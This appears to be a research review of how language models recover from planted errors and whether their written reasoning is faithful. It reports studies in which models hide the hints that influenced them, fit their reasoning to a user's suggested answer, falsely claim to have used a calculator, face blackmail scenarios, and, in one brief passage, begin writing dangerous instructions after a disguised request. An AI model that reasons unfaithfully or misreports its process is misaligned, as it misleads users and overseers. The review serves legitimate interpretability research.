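Supplying a single word can make a model much more likely to correct an error. Suppose that after a planted error, a model writes "Wait" 2% of the time and then reaches the right answer in 80% of those cases. Corrections that begin this way make up only 1.6% of its answers because the model rarely begins one. If a researcher supplies "Wait", the figure rises to 80%, although the model's probabilities have not changed.

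Tsui found a plausible reason in the data that developers use to train chatbots after pretraining. In five widely used collections of example answers, the median example contained no words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two collections of text written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Those examples tend to be much longer, which accounts for some of the difference.

Tsui also changed the internal state of two models directly, leaving the text and the softmax unchanged. Tsui recorded the state at the last token of each error, both with the error in the model's own text and with it in the user's message, and computed the average difference. Shifting the state by this difference, towards the user-message version, made the models correct more of the errors planted in their own text. On GSM8K-SC, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.9% to 31.4% at the strongest setting,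 while a random shift of the same size left it at 2.8%. This is good evidence that a model's representation of whose turn contains the error affects whether the model corrects it.

"Wait" barely moved the internal state in that direction, so it works differently. Tsui suggests that the models learned in pretraining that writers often recheck their work after such words.

Every question in the benchmark contains an error, so these results don't measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer, which could happen if the word were added to every answer.

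### Errors the models had made themselves

An error inserted into a model's text may be easier for the model to correct than one it wrote itself, because it might never have made the inserted error. Tsui therefore collected wrong answers that three small models had written and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors as if they came from the user. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of these errors, depending on the model and the data.

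Tsui treats these figures as a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch, though some of the corrections may be lucky second attempts. The models failed to correct around nine in ten of their own errors even when the errors appeared to be someone else's. They probably failed on these mainly because they lacked the ability, not because they were committed to what they had written. The 64.5% figure shows how strongly a planted error can keep a model from making a correction it is capable of, but not how often this happens in ordinary use, as Tsui also points out.

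### Seven ways to disturb a chain of thought

Models that reason before answering are much better at recovering from planted errors. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct reasoning by nine open models and cut it off at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through. They changed the text at the cut in one of seven ways and had the same model continue eight times:

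- Another model added a correct step.
- Another model paraphrased all the reasoning so far.
- Random characters made the last step unreadable.
- A paragraph from Wikipedia replaced the last step.
- Another model added a wrong step.
- Another model added a false mathematical fact.
- The opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic replaced the last step.

A model counted as having recovered if at least five of its eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered almost every time on mathematics, science and logic problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. Disturbances early in a solution did more harm than later ones. The two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time when five wrong steps were placed at different points in the same solution.

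These recovery rates seem to conflict with those from the restart experiments on thinking traps, where models that continued after an early mistake seldom reached the right answer. The choice of problems probably explains most of the difference. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, while the traps came from problems that the models had failed. A model that can solve a problem can usually reject a false step in it. But if a model made the mistake because the problem was too hard for it, rereading the mistake may not help.

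In a further test, von Recum and colleagues had one model continue the disturbed reasoning of another. QwQ-32B recovered in about 97% of cases from reasoning begun by the smallest model. The smallest model recovered in 67% of cases from reasoning begun by QwQ-32B, compared with 65% from its own. Recovery depended far more on the ability of the model that continued the reasoning than on which model had begun it.

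Expressing doubt seems to help models recover. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share jumped after most disturbances and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in runs that ended with the right answer.

Paraphrasing had the opposite effect, although it kept the content correct. The paraphrases removed most of the hedging, leaving doubt in only 6.8% of sentences, and the models continued in the same assertive style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of their sentences. For most models, the rest of the reasoning became much shorter, often by about 60%. Paraphrasing also reduced accuracy more consistently than any other disturbance, including the false fact. So models continue the style of a prefix as well as its claims, and a confident style can reduce accuracy even when every claim is true.

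Recovery also takes extra computation. After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9% to 32% more than in their original reasoning. After a Wikipedia paragraph, the increase ranged from 53% to 665%. The ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so the interruption itself probably caused most of its increase.

Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding "Wait" after each disturbance in the logic problems. On average, it raised the recovery rate after a wrong step or a false fact by about one percentage point or less, since the models usually recovered anyway. It helped most, by up to 20.5 points, when the reasoning had switched to an unrelated topic. After a correct step, it changed the rate by between −0.04 and 0.57 points, so it did almost no harm to correct reasoning. This partly answers the question that Tsui's benchmark leaves open.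 But reasoning models have learned what to do after such a word, and a chatbot without that training may react differently.

### Cutting a solution and writing the end again

Researchers can also test how firmly a prefix fixes the answer without inserting anything into it. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut each solution after 75% of its tokens, had the model write the rest again, and checked whether it reached the same final answer. They cite the test with seven disturbances.

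Correct answers came back more often than wrong ones for all five models on all four sets of competition-level problems. The table shows the results for GPT-OSS-120B.

| Problems | Correct answers reproduced | Wrong answers reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% |
| HMMT February 2026 | 87.8% | 48.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% |
| Brumo 2025 | 83.8% | 56.7% |

Across all models, between 14% and 62% of wrong answers recurred, so a wrong answer often changed even when three quarters of the original reasoning was kept. The new answer was not necessarily right. A problem usually has many possible wrong answers but only one right one, and an uncertain model may move from one wrong answer to another. Measuring how much the prefix contributes would also require knowing how often two independent attempts reach the same wrong answer.

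The difference can improve a majority vote. In the voting scheme that worked best on the hardest problems, Iwase and colleagues give an answer a full vote if a solution and its rewrite agree on it. If they disagree, each of the two answers gets one eighth of a vote.

Suppose three of five solutions give the answer 12 and two give the correct answer, 15. Both solutions that gave 15 reach it again. Of the three that gave 12, one reaches 12 again and the others change to 9 and 20. The answer 12 wins the ordinary vote three to two, but 15 wins the weighted vote 2 to 1.25.

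Iwase and colleagues prove when this works in the simplest case, with only two possible answers and an unlimited number of solutions. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a single solution is correct, and let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be the rates at which correct and wrong answers come back. If a solution and its rewritten version disagree, they add equal weight to both sides and cancel out. The correct answer therefore wins if $\pi r_C > (1-\pi) r_W$, or

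$$\pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

At the FrontierScience rates in the table, this threshold is about 25%, while an ordinary vote needs more than 50%. The vote can still fail if wrong answers are stable, for example because a model has the same misconception every time.

The weighted vote needed far fewer tokens than an ordinary vote to nearly match the accuracy of a very large ordinary vote. It reduced token use by a median factor of 4.6 and a maximum factor of 21, counting the tokens used for rewriting. It did worse than the ordinary vote for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where a single solution was already right about 90% of the time.

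### What different kinds of training change

Training methods that aim to reduce early commitment can also be used to test what causes it, if researchers track what each method changes.

| Method | Probabilities during writing | Prefixes during training | Can earlier text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples with corrections | Local | Text that contains mistakes | No |
| Reinforcement learning for self-correction | Local | The model's own attempts | No, but the model can write a new attempt |
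| Energy-based fine-tuning | Local | Correct text, then a few of the model's own tokens | No |
| Latent lookahead | Local | Correct text, plus an internal draft | Only the internal draft |
| Text diffusion | Local at each position | Texts with missing or altered tokens | Yes, in some versions |

These methods all keep the local softmax rather than replacing it with a single sum over all complete texts, so if they reduce errors, they do so by improving something else.

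### Examples that contain corrections

Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of written reasoning from a collection in which corrections are common. The average blind spot fell by 76%.

| Questions | Model's error, before | Model's error, after | User's error, before | User's error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
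| PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% |

The model corrected many more errors in its own answers on all three sets, but it became worse at correcting the user's errors on two of them. The blind spot is a ratio of the two accuracies, so this decline exaggerates the improvement. On SCLI5, the blind spot fell from 83% to 9%, but it would have fallen only to 22% if accuracy on the user's errors had stayed the same.

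The training still used teacher forcing, but the prefixes now included mistakes and the writer's response to them. A model can therefore learn to recover from errors under teacher forcing if its training examples contain them. In the debate over LeCun's argument, Razied had expected this to require an enormous collection of mistakes and corrections. Here, a few thousand examples made a large difference, probably because the model had already learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

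More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, but the model still improved on mathematics problems, so it seems to have learned a general habit. Some of the improvement could also come from extra computation, because a model that learns to write out its reasoning does more computation before it answers.

### Rewards for a better second attempt

In reinforcement learning for self-correction, a model practises correcting its own mistakes. According to von Recum and colleagues, a method called SCoRe trains a model to correct its work in a second attempt and improves its reasoning. A later method, S²R, rewards a model for checking and correcting its work. It improved accuracy in mathematics with limited training data.

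The first attempt stays in the prefix, and the model writes the second attempt with the same softmax. If training makes the second attempt more accurate, it has changed how the model continues after its own errors. But some of the gain could come from the extra computation in a second attempt.

Training a model to revise its mistakes risks making it change correct answers too. Von Recum and colleagues cite work by Jie Huang and colleagues, who found that models often change correct answers to wrong ones when they review their work without outside hints. Whether revision improves accuracy depends on how often the model was right to begin with. Suppose 80% of its first answers are correct, and a review corrects 20% of the wrong answers but makes 10% of the correct ones wrong. The review then gains 4 percentage points and loses 8, so accuracy falls to 76%. If only 40% of the first answers had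 been correct, the same review would have raised accuracy to 48%.

A benchmark in which every answer contains an error measures only the benefit of revision, not the harm from changing correct answers. A reward for a correct final answer accounts for both, because the model loses the reward when it replaces a correct answer with a wrong one.

### Energy-based fine-tuning

Energy-based fine-tuning trains an ordinary language model, although its name suggests a globally normalized one. In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) start from a correct passage and have the model write several continuations of eight tokens each. A frozen copy of the model converts each continuation, and the true one, into a list of numbers that represent its content and structure. A continuation earns a higher reward if its numbers resemble those of the true text, and a lower one if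 they resemble those of the model's other continuations. The penalty for resembling other continuations keeps the model from writing the same thing every time.

The method's name comes from a theoretical version that penalizes moving too far from the original model. The ideal model under this penalty would be energy-based, as in reinforcement learning with such a penalty. Jelassi and colleagues left the penalty out of their experiments.

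The method was compared with ordinary fine-tuning under teacher forcing and with reinforcement learning that rewards code for passing tests. The table shows the best results with Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on programming questions. The last column measures how poorly the model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

| Training | Solved with greedy decoding | Solved in at least one of 16 attempts | Prediction loss |
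|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Teacher forcing | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

The model solved more problems when trained on its own text, by either of the two methods, than when trained with teacher forcing. This fits Jelassi and colleagues' complaint that teacher forcing leaves models unprepared for their own mistakes.

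However, energy-based fine-tuning also improved the prediction loss, which measures how well the model predicts each token after a correct prefix. This is exactly what teacher forcing trains. The model therefore became better in general, and its higher scores need not come from better recovery after its own mistakes. In training, the model also never saw more than a few of its own tokens at a time. Jelassi and colleagues did not insert errors into the model's text or count false claims.

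The method also works on raw code, which has no tests. There it solved 54.8% of problems with greedy decoding, compared with 50.4% for teacher forcing. Each training step is slower because the model has to generate text. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters.

An earlier method does bring global normalization into training. Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, make use of the overall level of the scores at each step, which the softmax cancels. They define a second model from the same scores, in which this level matters:

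$$p(\text{prefix}, v) = q(\text{prefix}) \cdot \frac{e^{s(v \mid \text{prefix})}}{Z}$$

Here $q(\text{prefix})$ is the ordinary model's probability of the prefix, and $Z$ is one constant for all prefixes of the same length. If all the scores after a bad prefix are low, the second model gives that prefix a lower probability than the ordinary model does, so it can avoid label bias. For example, if the exponentials of the scores add up to 2 after one prefix and to 4 on average, the second model gives that prefix half the probability that the ordinary model does.

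Wang and colleagues train the two models together, using text that the ordinary model writes. They report better results than comparable methods in language modelling, translation and image generation. Their method comes closer to testing normalization than the other methods do, but it changes two things at once, because the model also trains on its own text. A fair test would add a comparison in which the model trains on its own text without the second model.

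### Drafting the next tokens internally

Latent lookahead, the method of Noci and colleagues, gives the model more computation before it picks a token. At a chosen position, usually right after the question, the model feeds its internal state back into itself several times. Each pass adds one element to an internal draft, and training pushes the elements to predict the next several tokens of the correct text. Later elements can change earlier ones. After these passes, the model picks a visible token, still using a softmax.

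A Sudoku puzzle shows why this could help. Suppose the first empty cell could hold 1 or 3, but a later cell in the same row can only hold 3. A model that fills in the first cell immediately has to guess. If it works out the later cell internally first, it can rule out 3 for the first cell and write 1.

Noci and colleagues trained small two-layer models from scratch on puzzles. They also tested "pause tokens", which give the model extra positions to compute with but do not train it to predict future tokens at those positions.

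| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| Sudoku, 9 × 9 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| Paths in a graph (ProsQA) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

This is evidence that limited computation causes bad early choices, at least in puzzles. But more computation alone was not enough. Pause tokens did not help with the larger Sudoku puzzles, and an ordinary 32-layer model solved only 80.0% of the small ones. What the model learned to do with the computation also mattered. Being able to revise the draft helped too, since accuracy was lower when later elements could not change earlier ones.

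The method helped little when Noci and colleagues added it to models that were already pretrained. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B improved from 46.3% to at most 47.0%, and it did not improve on Sudoku. OLMo-2-1B gained or lost about a point on most tests, and its largest gain was 2.8 points. Noci and colleagues trained each model only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. They suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead to some extent. If so, the puzzle results exaggerate what the method would do for a chatbot. Training also takes a lot of compute, because the model has to produce the draft one element at a time.

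### Models that can rewrite

Text diffusion models don't have to write from left to right. A typical one starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, using everything already written on both sides, so it could write the explanation before the verdict. In the simplest versions, a token can't change once it is filled in, so an early mistake is as permanent as in an ordinary model. Only versions that can later blank out or replace tokens can remove a false "No".

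These models also normalize locally, with a separate softmax for each blank, so they can contradict themselves when they fill in several blanks at once. Suppose an answer should read either "Yes, it is prime" or "No, it is composite", each with probability one half. If the model fills in the first and last words in the same step, it chooses them independently and produces a contradiction half the time. Filling them in one after the other avoids this but takes more steps.

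Noci and colleagues mention large gains from text diffusion on Sudoku. These gains may come from choosing a good order for filling in the cells rather than from rewriting, since some cells are much easier to fill in first. Sudoku's rules also make errors easy to detect, whereas a false statement about a senator's college can fit perfectly with the text around it, so a model that is free to replace it may leave it unchanged.

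## Whether written reasoning settles the answer or defends it

Being able to rewrite a reasoning step helps only if the answer depends on that step. Suppose a model is asked whether 9677 is prime, writes that 13 divides it, and concludes that it is composite. The model may have written the false step by mistake and then based its verdict on it. This is a text-driven error, and the model might have answered correctly if it had written something else. Or the model may have settled on "composite" by the time it finished reading the question. In that case, the step about 13 only justifies a verdict the model would have given anyway, which researchers call post-hoc reasoning.

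Both cases can produce exactly the same text, but experimenters can tell them apart by changing the step. If they delete the claim about 13 and let the model continue, a text-driven error should often disappear, while a model that had already settled on "composite" should produce another false factor. Only text-driven errors involve commitment through sampled tokens. The other kind, a post-hoc error, would usually survive a switch from local to global normalization in decoding, because nearly all the texts the model is likely to write end in the same wrong verdict.

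When GPT-4 snowballed, it gave its answer before its explanation, so the explanation could not have caused the answer. Reasoning written before an answer could cause it, but *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, warns against assuming that it does. Lanham's team cut the reasoning off after each sentence and checked what the model would answer. If further sentences no longer change the answer, those sentences are probably post-hoc. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that cues in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an expert, could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning.

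### Corrupting one step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether the text causes the answer by corrupting one step and making the model continue from it. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small open model from Google. The questions came from GSM8K, from MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and from BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. They kept 7,691 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three steps, then did the following:

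1. They chose a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the reasoning.
2. They corrupted it in one of seven ways. In mathematics problems, they changed a number or swapped an operator. In the others, they confidently asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the right one, reversed a conclusion, inserted a misleading analogy or denied a factual premise.
3. They deleted everything after that step and had Gemma continue with greedy decoding.

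This produced 21,238 labelled continuations. Gemma silently ignored the error in 45.3% of them, corrected it in 26.9% and carried it forward to a wrong answer in 27.8%. The next table gives the share carried forward for Gemma and two other models, with each model's ordinary accuracy in brackets.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
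| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma carried errors forward more often on questions it found harder. The kinds of corruption differed between question sets, so comparing whole sets is not quite fair, but the pattern also holds within MMLU, where the kinds were the same. Gemma carried forward 7.5% of errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts. The global facts figure comes from only 54 continuations, but college mathematics, with 90, had a similar rate of 52.2%.

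Jia and Mu also applied the same kind of corruption to easy and hard problems, changing numbers or operators. Gemma carried forward 3.9% of the errors in GSM8K and 64.5% in BBH's multistep arithmetic. The size of the change hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number did as much harm as doubling it. A regression over 28,584 continuations explained only about 11% of the total variation, by a rough calculation from the published counts. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of that explained variation and the type of corruption for 0.8%.

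Some of the effect of difficulty may come from lucky guesses. Gemma's accuracy in college mathematics was 36%, with four options per question. If it guessed evenly whenever it did not know the answer, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses. Almost any change to the reasoning might alter such an answer, even a change that adds no error. However, Jia and Mu found that words from the corrupted step reappeared more often in continuations that carried the error forward, so Gemma was using the false content at least some of the time. Comparing corrupted steps with harmlessly reworded ones would show how much of the effect comes from changing the reasoning at all, rather than from the error.

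### How far to trust the labels

The division between ignored and corrected errors depends heavily on a judge model. Keyword rules labelled the clear cases, and Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, labelled the ambiguous ones. Jia and Mu then had the 15,336 continuations that had not carried the error forward judged again, using four different wordings of the instructions. The share labelled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. A continuation that uses the right number without mentioning the wrong one could reasonably go in either category.

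Two annotators also labelled 500 continuations without seeing the existing labels. Of the 119 that the study had labelled as corrected, they judged that 86 had ignored the error, so the 26.9% is probably too high. They agreed with the study's labels 96.2% of the time on whether Gemma had carried the error forward. The main weakness was in BBH, where the automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. In a small random sample, the annotators put the share carried forward at 24% for BBH, instead of 44%, and at 15% for MMLU. The difference between the two sets remains but is smaller than in the main results.

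The errors that Gemma carried forward are good evidence that the text caused its mistakes, since it had answered the same questions correctly before the corruption. The errors it ignored do not show that its reasoning was post-hoc, because it still had the question in its prefix and could have worked out the answer again. It may also have ignored some steps because they did not fit the surrounding text. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in scenarios where a model decides whether to blackmail someone. Inserting handwritten sentences barely changed the decision, but sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. Tests with artificial errors may therefore understate how much a model depends on its own text.

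The low rates for DeepSeek fit the earlier finding that models trained to reason recover well from planted errors. But Jia and Mu corrupted the steps that DeepSeek wrote after its main reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the prefix, the model could have taken the right answer from it.

### Hints that the reasoning does not mention

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints towards the same wrong option. For example, one hint presented that option as a Stanford professor's answer, and another presented it as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. Young counted an answer as influenced if the model switched to the hinted option.

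There were 10,276 influenced answers, excluding those for a hint that only reordered the options. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had no clear relation to model size. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9% for the professor hint and 35.5% for the hint about a supposed earlier answer.

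These levels are uncertain, because another classifier gave an overall rate of 82.6% and a rate of 97.3% for the professor hint. Young adapted the design from a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, and reports their rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes part of the difference to more explicit hints.

Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. A model that is unsure of its answer may change it when anything in the prompt changes, and will sometimes pick the hinted option by chance. Reordering the options led to 186 switches to the target, compared with 650 when the hint was a supposed earlier answer. If a similar number of those 650 happened by chance, the model had no influence from the hint to acknowledge in more than a quarter of them.

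How often researchers find a hint acknowledged also depends on where they look. Young reports in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) that someone who read only the final answers would miss more than half of the cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 11.8% of 10,506 cases, neither the reasoning nor the final answer mentioned the hint.

### Whether an unmentioned hint acts through the text

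A model can leave out a hint and still reach its answer through the reasoning it writes. The hint might lead it to recall only facts that favour one option, for instance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate the two routes. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, and $c$ and $c_h$ the reasoning that the model writes for each. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then, averaged over questions,

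$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)$$

The direct effect is how much the hint changes the probability of the hinted answer when the reasoning stays the same. The indirect effect is how much the reasoning written with the hint changes that probability after the hint is removed. Suppose the hinted answer starts with a probability of 10%. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises it to 25%, and using the new reasoning with the original question raises it to 50%. The direct effect is then 15 percentage points and the indirect effect is 40, so most of the hint's influence goes through the written reasoning.

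Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning that had not mentioned the hint, mainly with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and found both effects. When the prompt's metadata revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which suggests post-hoc reasoning. When black squares marked the suggested option, the indirect effect was usually larger. However, their judge recognized only 31% of the texts that mentioned a hint. Some of the reasoning classified as not mentioning the hint may therefore have mentioned it and carried it into the new prompt, which would inflate the indirect effect.

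Macar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the texts by hand. They used 40 MMLU questions on which a hint made DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B at least 10 percentage points more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they picked one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence in turn, attached the part they kept to the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

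The model gave the hinted answer more often as the transplanted text got longer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, so it had fewer occasions to reconsider. This reasoning was unfaithful because it left out an important influence. But it also misled the same model without the hint, so it was not merely a defence of a settled answer.

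Unlucky sampling only partly explains such errors. The hint influenced the answer through the written reasoning, by making biased sentences more likely throughout. A different decoding method might find a less biased line of reasoning, but removing the hint would remove the source of the bias.

### Opposite questions with the same answer

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found contradictory reasoning without adding any hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions in which swapping two names reverses the correct answer. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. In their example, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered "No" to the first question by comparing hemispheres. It also answered "No" to the second, arguing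 that "south of" has no practical meaning for places so far apart. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

They tested 15 models, with ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model had a general bias towards "Yes" or "No" on that type of comparison, and the errors matched that bias. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 13.49%. The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

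The same wrong answer kept returning even though each attempt was sampled separately, so a chance slip early in the text is an unlikely cause. Temperature also made little difference for GPT-4o-mini, whose rate was 13.1% at a temperature of 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly predict the bias from the models' internal states before the reasoning began. They interpret this as post-hoc reasoning, in which the model leans towards an answer and then finds facts or arguments to support it.

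They acknowledge that the order of the names could instead affect which facts the model recalls. If one order usually leads the model to recall the wrong release date for a film, it will usually reach the same wrong answer. The error would then be systematic, but it would come from what the model wrote rather than from a prior leaning. In some cases, though, the model kept the same facts and changed only the argument, which fits a prior leaning better.

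### Answers that can be read before the reasoning ends

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the network while the model is still reasoning. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. At many points in the reasoning, the researchers tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They used a probe to predict it from the model's internal states. They interrupted the model and made it answer at once. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the model had indicated.

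On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the beginning, while the reader could identify the answer only later. On GPQA, all three methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and of the reader rose. A difference near zero means that the internal answer and the text developed together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, so its written reasoning on GPQA lagged further behind its internal state than DeepSeek-R1's did.

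In 215 of 522 MMLU responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In one of these, about the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all the options three times, but the probe's confidence never changed. In another MMLU response, about Python, the probe's top answer was at first the one that was right for an older version of Python. It changed when the model wrote that the question was about Python 3. Backtracking and similar reconsiderations were about half as frequent per step in the MMLU responses where the probe stayed confident throughout.

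These results support the view that written reasoning is post-hoc on easy questions and contributes to the answer on hard ones. Jia and Mu found the same relation to difficulty by a different method. But Boppana and colleagues were predicting the model's final answer, right or wrong, and on easy questions it was usually right. Reasoning that only elaborates a correct memory may waste tokens, but it does not commit the model to anything false.

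Being able to predict a model's answer from its internal state does not prove that the state causes the answer. Jia and Mu could partly predict from Gemma's internal state whether it would carry an error forward, but pushing the state along the probe's direction did not change whether Gemma carried the error forward.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, therefore also tested for causes. They gave four kinds of yes-or-no questions to five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. On questions about anachronisms, social behaviour and sports, a probe could usually predict the answer well from the model's internal state just before the reasoning began. It did worse on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. When they replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of the answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of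 model and task, so the models mostly did not need the written reasoning to reach their answers.

However, when Cox and colleagues substituted misleading reasoning, every model changed more than half of its answers about anachronisms. An answer that forms early is therefore not necessarily final. A model may be able to answer without reasoning and still follow a false argument placed in its prefix.

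The researchers also pushed the models' internal states towards the opposite answer while the models were reasoning. This often reversed the answer, and the reasoning changed to match. In one example, a model that had reasoned correctly about a sports question without the push wrote with it that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Pushes of the same size in random directions also changed answers, but less often. Because the push continued throughout the reasoning, the experiment does not show that the state before the first word of reasoning decided the answer by itself.

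Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, report similar results for models that decide whether to use a software tool. A probe could sometimes read the decision before the model wrote its first word of reasoning. Pushing the model's internal state reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning often justified the new decision.

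### Working backwards from a suggested answer

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) contains the most detailed case of reasoning fitted to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced its output. In one problem, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5. It could not calculate the cosine directly, but the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Claude gave the cosine as 0.8, which is 4 divided by 5. The actual cosine of 23423 radians is about 0.76.

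The trace showed that Claude had derived the 0.8 from the suggested answer of 4 and the multiplication by 5 that came next. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for either number, Claude became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning changed to reach the new one. In a similar problem with the square root of 0.64, which Claude could calculate, Claude reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

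This is strong evidence for post-hoc reasoning in one example. The tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and they chose their examples from those. The method also did not show why Claude relied on the suggestion.

When the cosine problem came without a suggested answer, Claude made a different kind of error. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the trace showed no sign of a real calculation, so the number was apparently a guess. If so, no final answer was fixed in advance, and the written guess determined the one Claude gave. The same problem can therefore produce a post-hoc error or a text-driven one, depending on whether the prompt suggests an answer.

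Lindsey and colleagues also describe a commitment that lasted only a few words. A disguised request led Claude to start writing dangerous instructions. Partway through the sentence, grammar and consistency with the prefix made it very likely to continue, and its next good opportunity to refuse came when the sentence or clause ended.

### When unfaithful reasoning is evidence about decoding

A decoding method can prevent an error only if the model has a reasonable chance of writing something that leads to the right answer. Let $o$ be the opening part of a piece of reasoning. The probability of a right answer is

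$$P(\text{right}) = \sum_o P(o)\,P(\text{right} \mid o)$$

Suppose 60% of a model's attempts begin with a false step, and 20% of those succeed, while the other 40% begin well, and 90% of those succeed. Plain sampling gives the right answer in 48% of attempts. A method that always chose the good opening would raise this to 90%. But if the model succeeded 10% of the time after either opening, choosing between them would make no difference.

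Unfaithful reasoning is therefore evidence about decoding when the answer changes with the sampled text. Researchers can test whether it does by regenerating the reasoning from different points while keeping the model and prompt fixed. The experiments on thinking traps did this, and restarting before the early mistake helped. Jia and Mu showed that corrupting reasoning steps can change the answer, but they supplied the errors themselves and did not compare decoding methods.

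If the model reaches the same wrong answer through many different arguments, decoding is a less likely cause. The model mostly did this on the paired questions. Temperature had a small effect, but another decoding method could still matter, because none of these tests sampled from a sharpened distribution over whole texts.

If a model's written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that alone doesn't show whether the reasoning settled the answer or defended it. The hint may have affected the answer directly or by biasing the reasoning. In Macar and colleagues' experiment, it acted at least partly through the text, but even there it had changed the model's scores before the model sampled any token.

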